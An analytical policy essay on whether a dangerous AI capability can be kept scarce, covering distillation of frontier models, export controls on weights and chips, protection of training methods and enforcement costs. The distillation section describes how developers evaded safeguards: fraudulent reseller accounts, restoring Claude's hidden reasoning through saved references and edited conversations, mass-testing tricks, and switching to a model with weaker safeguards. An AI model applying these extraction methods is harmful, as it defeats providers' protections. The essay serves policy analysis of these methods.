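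Even a few thousand of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Any model that the public can query is vulnerable to distillation, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful as training data. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but Sokhansanj thinks that breaking such terms is generally not a crime in the United States, though using false identities to get around a ban might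 be.

### What transfers and what doesn't

Distillation copies skills that show up in a model's answers, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through a problem. It can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and whoever does it still needs a capable base model and chips to train it on. Obscure facts probably transfer badly, since the new model learns only those that come up in the exchanges it trains on.

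Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that refusals don't transfer either. It also reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. If so, blocking questions about viruses would not fully prevent a student from gaining the original model's virology skills. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the report doesn't describe the experiments behind it.

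The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation have to wait for someone else's breakthroughs. That holds back a company that wants to lead, but it matters much less for copying a fixed capability, because once the teacher model has the skill, the developer copying it doesn't need another breakthrough.

### What Anthropic says Chinese developers collected

Most published figures on this kind of copying come from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and by September it had accused seven.

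| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

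The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors, and Anthropic gave no count for it.

These conversations are numerous but contain few tokens by the standards of model training. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, compared with the trillions used in a model's initial training. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the collection would cost about $7.5 million. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that resellers in China charge as much as 70% to 90% below official prices, which would reduce the cost to about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

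The resellers create accounts with fake identities or stolen payment cards and pass their customers' requests on to Claude. Many of these customers are students, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use the model. Some resellers also save the conversations and sell them to AI developers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that offered American models and none of MiniMax's.

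The most valuable material is Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides. The service returns a summary, plus a coded reference that lets Claude find the full reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations, and got Claude to restore the full text. Another developer tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. In July, Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that anyone was getting hidden reasoning, but wrote that doing so would change the legal case.

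### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says in its February account that it matched internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the data attached to each request. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

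Copying can be much harder to detect by looking at accounts one at a time. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is easy to notice. But Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days using 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, which is no more than an ordinary user might send. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to an organization and ban them together.

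Outsiders can't check these attributions, since only Anthropic has the records. The counts also don't equal training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and one pool of accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But OpenAI has separately accused users linked to Moonshot AI of trying to extract its models' reasoning, and Google has reported similar campaigns, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the pattern.

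GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that ended the head start Anthropic had given defenders, is the case most relevant to a ban. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. As with public release, how well a skill is protected depends on the least careful company.

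Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Z.ai still came close to Mythos Preview's exploit-building score within five months. Keeping the strongest model off the market prevented others from copying it, but they could reach a similar level by learning from weaker models and doing their own training.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

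On November 20, two committees of the US House of Representatives concluded in a joint report that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Their investigation, which began in April, looked at American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists unauthorized distillation among the subjects covered. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They also drew on classified briefings, which the public can't evaluate.

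A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, also doubts that it is the main reason.

Sokhansanj argues that nobody knows. His best evidence was that DeepSeek made some of China's strongest models, yet Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges from it, far fewer than from Moonshot AI or MiniMax. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because data collected in July can't explain models that DeepSeek had already released.

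A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of the same base model, one with the harvested exchanges and one without, and measuring how much extra computation the second needs to catch up. Chinese companies could run this test on their own models but have little reason to publish the result. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the US government's testing center, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help.

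The second question matters more every month. A developer that can download a strong open-weight model can use it as a teacher, with access to all its output probabilities and no account that a provider could ban. Open models are about three months behind closed ones, so defenses around closed services protect only what the newest models can do. Those defenses also can't recover conversations that developers have already saved.

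### The October defenses and the delays of November

Anthropic has made its models' hidden reasoning harder to collect. A common way to trick a model into revealing this reasoning is to change earlier parts of the conversation. Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API customers can't do this in conversations that contain hidden reasoning. Users with suspicious accounts must verify their identity or lose access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%.

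That is a big reduction, but Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects. If Alibaba had collected 90% less from May to July, it would still have had about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report collected together. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, 300 times as many as the Shanghai researchers took from o1.

In late November there were signs that the defenses were having an effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same person said the release could slip to early 2027 or later because of a US rule that took effect on November 19, which requires a license to supply Chinese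 companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centers.

Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. That would move Kimi K4, which is not late yet, to around mid-2027. Moonshot AI has also reportedly responded to OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses by distilling Google and Meta models instead.

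A single source's explanation for one late model is weak evidence, because AI companies miss deadlines for many reasons. The new chip rule will make it hard to tell which measure caused any later delay. Comparing the two companies might help, since Moonshot AI rents computing abroad while Z.ai has partly switched on a data center with Chinese chips. If Z.ai falls behind despite having enough chips, it probably relied heavily on distillation. If only Moonshot AI falls behind, chips are the likelier explanation.

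Neither company has stopped. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model of 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Even if the reported delays are real and the defenses caused them, they amount to months. A delay of that length would help people who want time to prepare, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone could hold back a capability for thirty years.

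### Ideas are harder to guard than files

Followers can also save money by learning how the leader trained its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* examines how companies could protect these methods, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code on researchers' computers, documents, chat messages, and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

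Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of a large weights file for years, but a description of a new training method might fit in an email. Someone could also photograph it on a screen or explain it in conversation. Anyone who has a model's weights can see some of its design, so a company that publishes them also reveals part of its methods.

RAND's researchers identified 44 ways methods can leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also accidentally reveal a method in casual conversation or a conference talk.

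The main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. RAND defines five levels of protection for methods, on top of those for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a program to detect disloyal insiders. RAND thinks companies can probably start on all three now. The top two involve isolated, shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. RAND doesn't say which methods deserve this, but advises companies that may need it to start planning early, because buildings and vetting programs take years.

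Restricting who can share ideas disrupts research more than restricting access to weights, since most researchers can do their jobs without copying a weights file but not without discussing ideas. It also slows the work because people who don't know about a failed experiment may repeat it.

Researchers who change employers take a lot of knowledge with them even if they copy nothing. Without breaking a confidentiality agreement, they can remember which approaches failed and avoid months of wasted experiments. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023. Google had also published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Even a company that kept its staff from sharing the design could not have kept it secret if a university had discovered and published it first.

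When training is expensive, a competitor that learns the method still needs the chips. If the cost falls to $10,000, the method and the data may be the only scarce ingredients left. A ban would then depend more on keeping methods secret, even though more people would have worked with those methods by that time.

### Selling access or keeping the secret

If no outsider may query a model, competitors can't train their own models on its answers, but it also earns nothing from customers. Uren observes that the export controls briefly placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models. He expects the resellers to adapt to anything less than an outright ban.

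A company that couldn't sell its best models would lose a lot of revenue and struggle to pay for the next ones. A government could fund the work instead, but the holders would resemble weapons laboratories more than technology companies. The lost sales would also grow, because later models would have the dangerous skill too. A lasting ban might have to keep every general-purpose model above the dangerous level off the market, unless developers could separate that skill from the rest.

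Z.ai's failure with Fable suggests that safeguards can block the copying of a particular skill, but Anthropic's finding about general reasoning suggests that a follower may still recover some of that skill. Developers could test this by distilling a safeguarded model and checking whether the student has the skill the safeguards were meant to protect.

They could also sell only to customers they know, much as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, so that some defenders could still use the model. But if 50 organizations each had 1,000 engineers who made 100 requests a day, they would generate 5 million exchanges daily, more than Anthropic attributed to Z.ai in 17 days. Anyone who stole those transcripts could train a model on them, so each customer would have to guard its saved conversations for as long as the skill stayed dangerous.

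## What a lasting ban would have to police, and at what cost

A lasting ban would have to keep preventing all theft, public release, distillation and independent training, even as training gets cheaper. A government willing to fund that for five years might not fund it for thirty.

### How enforcement falls behind

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, describes how such a ban can break down. Each actor weighs what an AI capability is worth to it against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth paying, even if nobody's motives have changed. The authorities will tolerate only some of these actors having the capability, so they must hold back the rest. The ban fails if holding them back eventually takes more than the authorities can sustain.

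Controls can therefore weaken even if the law stays the same. Sytsma concludes that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost of a capability, which deters actors who were only just willing to pay. This delay is limited, but governments can extend it by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

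Controls that raise the cost of training may cause only a short delay. If the cost of training falls threefold a year, a control that doubles the cost delays everyone by about seven and a half months. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the delay is less than four months.

The table below, which isn't part of Sytsma's framework, roughly illustrates how the job of policing a ban could grow. It shows how many people in the world own at least as much as a training run costs. The figures assume that watching each of them costs $1,000 a year and, as before, that chips rent for $2.25 an hour.

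| Cost of training | Chips needed for a six-month run | People who own that much | Yearly cost of watching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100,000 | About 3,000 | $3 million |
| $10 million | 1,000 | About 2 million | $2 billion |
| $1 million | 100 | About 60 million | $60 billion |
| $10,000 | 1 | Over 2 billion | Over $2 trillion |

Counting companies, universities and governments would raise the figures in every row. On the other hand, hardly anyone counted in the table wants a dangerous model, and in the $1 billion row inspectors would watch data centers instead of people. But in the $10,000 row, monitoring would cost most of what the world spends on its armed forces. Automated monitoring at $10 a person would cut that to about $20 billion, which governments could afford, but software would have to check what two billion people do with their computers.

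### The rule that governments never enforced

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations would require a license. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) said the rule would keep advanced models away from malicious actors. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could still move weights to their own secure sites in most of the world. Officials would, by default, deny licenses to nearly everyone else. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the rule also covered weights produced abroad with chips under US control.

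BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required covered data centers to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a thief could copy all the weights out through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

But the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. A company needed a license to send its weights to a firm in Brazil, but not to publish them openly. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. With open models three months behind closed ones, that exemption would release a new closed model from control after about three months. The rule therefore targeted the frontier and could not have kept a fixed capability scarce for long.

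Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. This kind of policy would need to last for decades, but the rule was dropped after four months.

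### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than Biden's had. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their hacking capabilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

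Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but the controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted them on June 30 after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

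The order showed how quickly a government can cut off a closed model. It relied on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think BIS doesn't yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

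A private letter to one company is a weak basis for a permanent ban. Just Security notes that such letters leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat, and a court could strike this one down. Custody was not the problem, since Anthropic had its weights throughout. The letter also had no effect on other developers, and in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which anyone can use without Lutnick's permission.

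The government's review of new frontier models, which it previewed to companies in August, has the same gap. The review is voluntary, and American open-weight models are exempt (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell 2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering including these models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a review is ineffective unless the government bans models that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers.

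### Chip controls keep expanding

Controls on chips have lasted longer than controls on weights, and they show how the range of activity to police can grow. The United States introduced its current controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and, according to Covington, expanded them in October 2023, in April, October and December 2024, and in January 2025. In November 2026, BIS (2026) extended them to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The new rule also requires licenses for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

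These rules are meant to hold back China, not terrorists, and they grew because buyers found other ways to get computing power, not because training got cheaper. Within about four years, officials who had started by policing shipments to one country were also policing rented computers in others. The companies they were watching are large and well known, and small groups that hide would be harder to police.

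### Limits on training and research

MIRI, the nonprofit that produced the 60-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, has published the fullest proposal for policing AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, track chips to verify compliance, and stop dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The restrictions would last until development could continue without risks such as human extinction.

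MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the best-guarded laboratories, from building superintelligence, whereas most advocates of nonproliferation would let the leading laboratories continue. But a lasting ban on models that help with weapons would probably need tools similar to MIRI's, including a cap on training, because guarding existing weights doesn't stop a newcomer from training its own model. Inspectors can't enforce a cap without knowing where the chips are.

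The limits on research matter because a fixed cap on training compute stops working as methods improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which takes about $2.5 million of computing. A skill that takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train today requires 500 times the cap. If better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, the skill fits under the cap in less than six years. If they cut it tenfold each year, it fits in less than three. The treaty's members could keep lowering the cap, but the ban would soon cover ordinary university projects. Otherwise, they would have to slow the improvement in methods.

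Limits on research are the only proposed measure that directly addresses the falling cost of training, but they are also the hardest to check. An experiment on eight chips looks like any other computing work, and two researchers can discuss an idea over lunch. RAND doubts that companies can keep their methods secret from determined spies, and a treaty would also have to stop people from discovering those methods independently.

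*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because people can copy weights instantly and train models covertly. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, also thinks the difficulty of verification makes AI different from earlier dual-use technologies. This view is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it is about right for a run on 100 chips. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues more carefully that today's governance is based on the assumption that capable models need big computing facilities, and may fail once small, decentralized models are good enough.

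*The Tragedy of Productivity* also contrasts AI with chemical and biological weapons, which carry a stigma and, it argues, leave physical traces. Leading in AI brings prestige, so a country that holds back looks weak. But the ban on biological weapons was less successful than this contrast suggests. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, went on to run an enormous secret weapons program until about the time the country collapsed.

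### When guarding the weights stops being enough

Custody alone can work only while everyone able to train the model agrees to keep it private. If training costs $1 billion, perhaps one or two dozen developers can afford it. Most of the top ones are American or Chinese, as Chan notes, so two governments could in principle bind nearly all of them. If training costs $10 million, thousands of organizations in many countries can afford it, and any one of them could end the monopoly by publishing its model.

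Guarding the weights therefore probably stops being enough once the cost of training falls to about $100 million, which many companies outside those two countries could afford. If the cost starts at $1 billion and falls threefold each year, that takes about two years. Below about $10 million, a few violent groups could also afford to train the model, and the authorities would have to directly police those who buy or rent chips.

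These figures assume that the leading developers cooperate, which they don't today. Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier, so custody is already not enough to contain general ability and hacking skill, even while these take a frontier budget to develop.

### What the public would pay

A lasting ban would have drawbacks beyond the monitoring it requires. A cap on training would stop some medical and scientific projects along with the dangerous ones, and inspectors would have to look inside data centers that hold other people's business secrets. The June order showed on a small scale how restrictions can hinder research, since it barred some of Anthropic's own staff from the models they worked on. The few organizations still allowed to train large models would also gain a great deal of power. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would raise harder free-speech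 questions than the ones Vagle raises about weights.

Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on how long the ban delays attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the choice between withholding a model and releasing it. Suppose that capable adversaries will get an equivalent model on their own after an average wait of 1/λ years, and that people discount future harm at a rate ρ per year. Compared with immediate release, withholding then avoids this share of the harm those adversaries would do:

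share avoided = ρ ÷ (λ + ρ)

With a discount rate of 5%, an average delay of thirty years avoids 60% of the harm, ten years a third, and one year about 5%. A three-month delay, roughly the current lag of open models, avoids about 1%. Defenders and researchers still lose the use of the model. If adversaries catch up fast enough, release can become the better choice, which the paper calls proliferation reversal.

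The shares look small partly because the model counts harm into the indefinite future. A one-year delay still prevents a full year of attacks. The model also separates capable adversaries from opportunists, who would misuse a public AI model but couldn't build their own. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if being unable to recall a release is harmful enough, withholding remains better no matter how fast the adversaries are. That fits biology, where the fear is mostly of small groups. Where broad access helps defenders a great deal, as it may in much of ordinary software security, release can be better even if adversaries are slow.

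A ban could also fail without anyone noticing, because inspectors who find no violations can't tell whether none exist or they missed some. The loss of freedom that Toner fears might then come years before the failure became obvious.

### A catastrophe would cost more

Advocates can accept all these drawbacks and still support a ban, because even very intrusive monitoring is far less bad than human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods.

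The argument also works for smaller disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. That is a million expected deaths a year. A ban that halved the risk would prevent 500,000 of them. At $2 trillion a year, the highest cost in the table, each life saved would cost $4 million, less than the $10 million or more at which US agencies have typically valued preventing a death.

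The weak point is the assumption that a $2 trillion ban would halve the risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, halving the risk means cutting the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to about 90, so the ban would have to stop roughly 99% of them, even though anyone with $10,000 could train the model at home. A very large possible loss can justify paying a lot for a measure that works, but it doesn't make the measure more likely to work.

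### Could enforcement stop at the chip factories?

Advocates can better answer the growing number of people to watch by proposing to watch the chip supply instead. The number of advanced chipmakers doesn't rise when training gets cheaper, so this is the kind of slow-growing enforcement Sytsma recommends.

A ban enforced through chip sales would work best if the computing power needed to train a dangerous model stops falling while it is still fairly high. If training always takes 1,000 chips for six months, sellers can question anyone who orders that many without bothering customers who buy ten. If it takes 100 chips, the buyers they question will include many ordinary businesses and laboratories. If one chip is enough, controlling the supply means controlling who may own a powerful computer.

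Newer chips also do the work of several old ones, so smaller and smaller orders would be suspicious. The millions of chips already in use would last for years before wearing out. China makes its own AI chips, which Z.ai has begun to use, so American control of the supply would not be enough.

Chip controls would also do little about a model that is already public, since attackers can rent the few chips they need to run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, which would at least make renting riskier for a known extremist.

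Controlling the chip supply is probably the least burdensome way to prolong a ban. The ban might hold for decades for a skill that requires a large minimum amount of computing power, but nobody knows yet which dangerous skills do.

### Controlling what else an attack needs

Sytsma would use the delay created by controls on models to build defenses around the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce even after the models are easy to get. RAND's summary describes the long-run task as "controlling what turns them into AI harms".

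Efforts to prevent a biological attack would naturally start with the companies that make DNA to order. Canadian virologists reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 using DNA fragments they bought commercially. They were experts with a good laboratory. If AI someday gives novices some of that expertise, checking orders and customers will matter more than it does now.

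Watching suppliers also costs much less than watching everyone who could train a model. If there were 500 suppliers and inspecting each one cost $1 million a year, the total would be $500 million a year, whether training a model cost $1 billion or $10,000.

However, the argument that defeats a permanent ban on models could eventually defeat this one too. Machines that make DNA are getting cheaper and easier to use. If good ones end up in thousands of laboratories, inspectors will have to watch the machines instead of a few hundred suppliers. Manufacturers could build screening into each machine, but owners might disable it.

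Authorities still have more time to stop a biological attack than a software attack. The attacker has to obtain materials, grow an organism and avoid infecting himself, and at each step he may make a mistake or attract attention. Better AI advice can prevent some of those mistakes, but he still has to wait for deliveries to arrive and cultures to grow.

Cyberattacks depend on fewer such inputs. Ransomware gangs need a way to collect money, so rules for cryptocurrency exchanges can make their crimes less profitable. But those rules won't stop a saboteur who wants to black out a city, because he doesn't need to be paid. The only way to deny him a target is to fix the vulnerabilities in the power grid.
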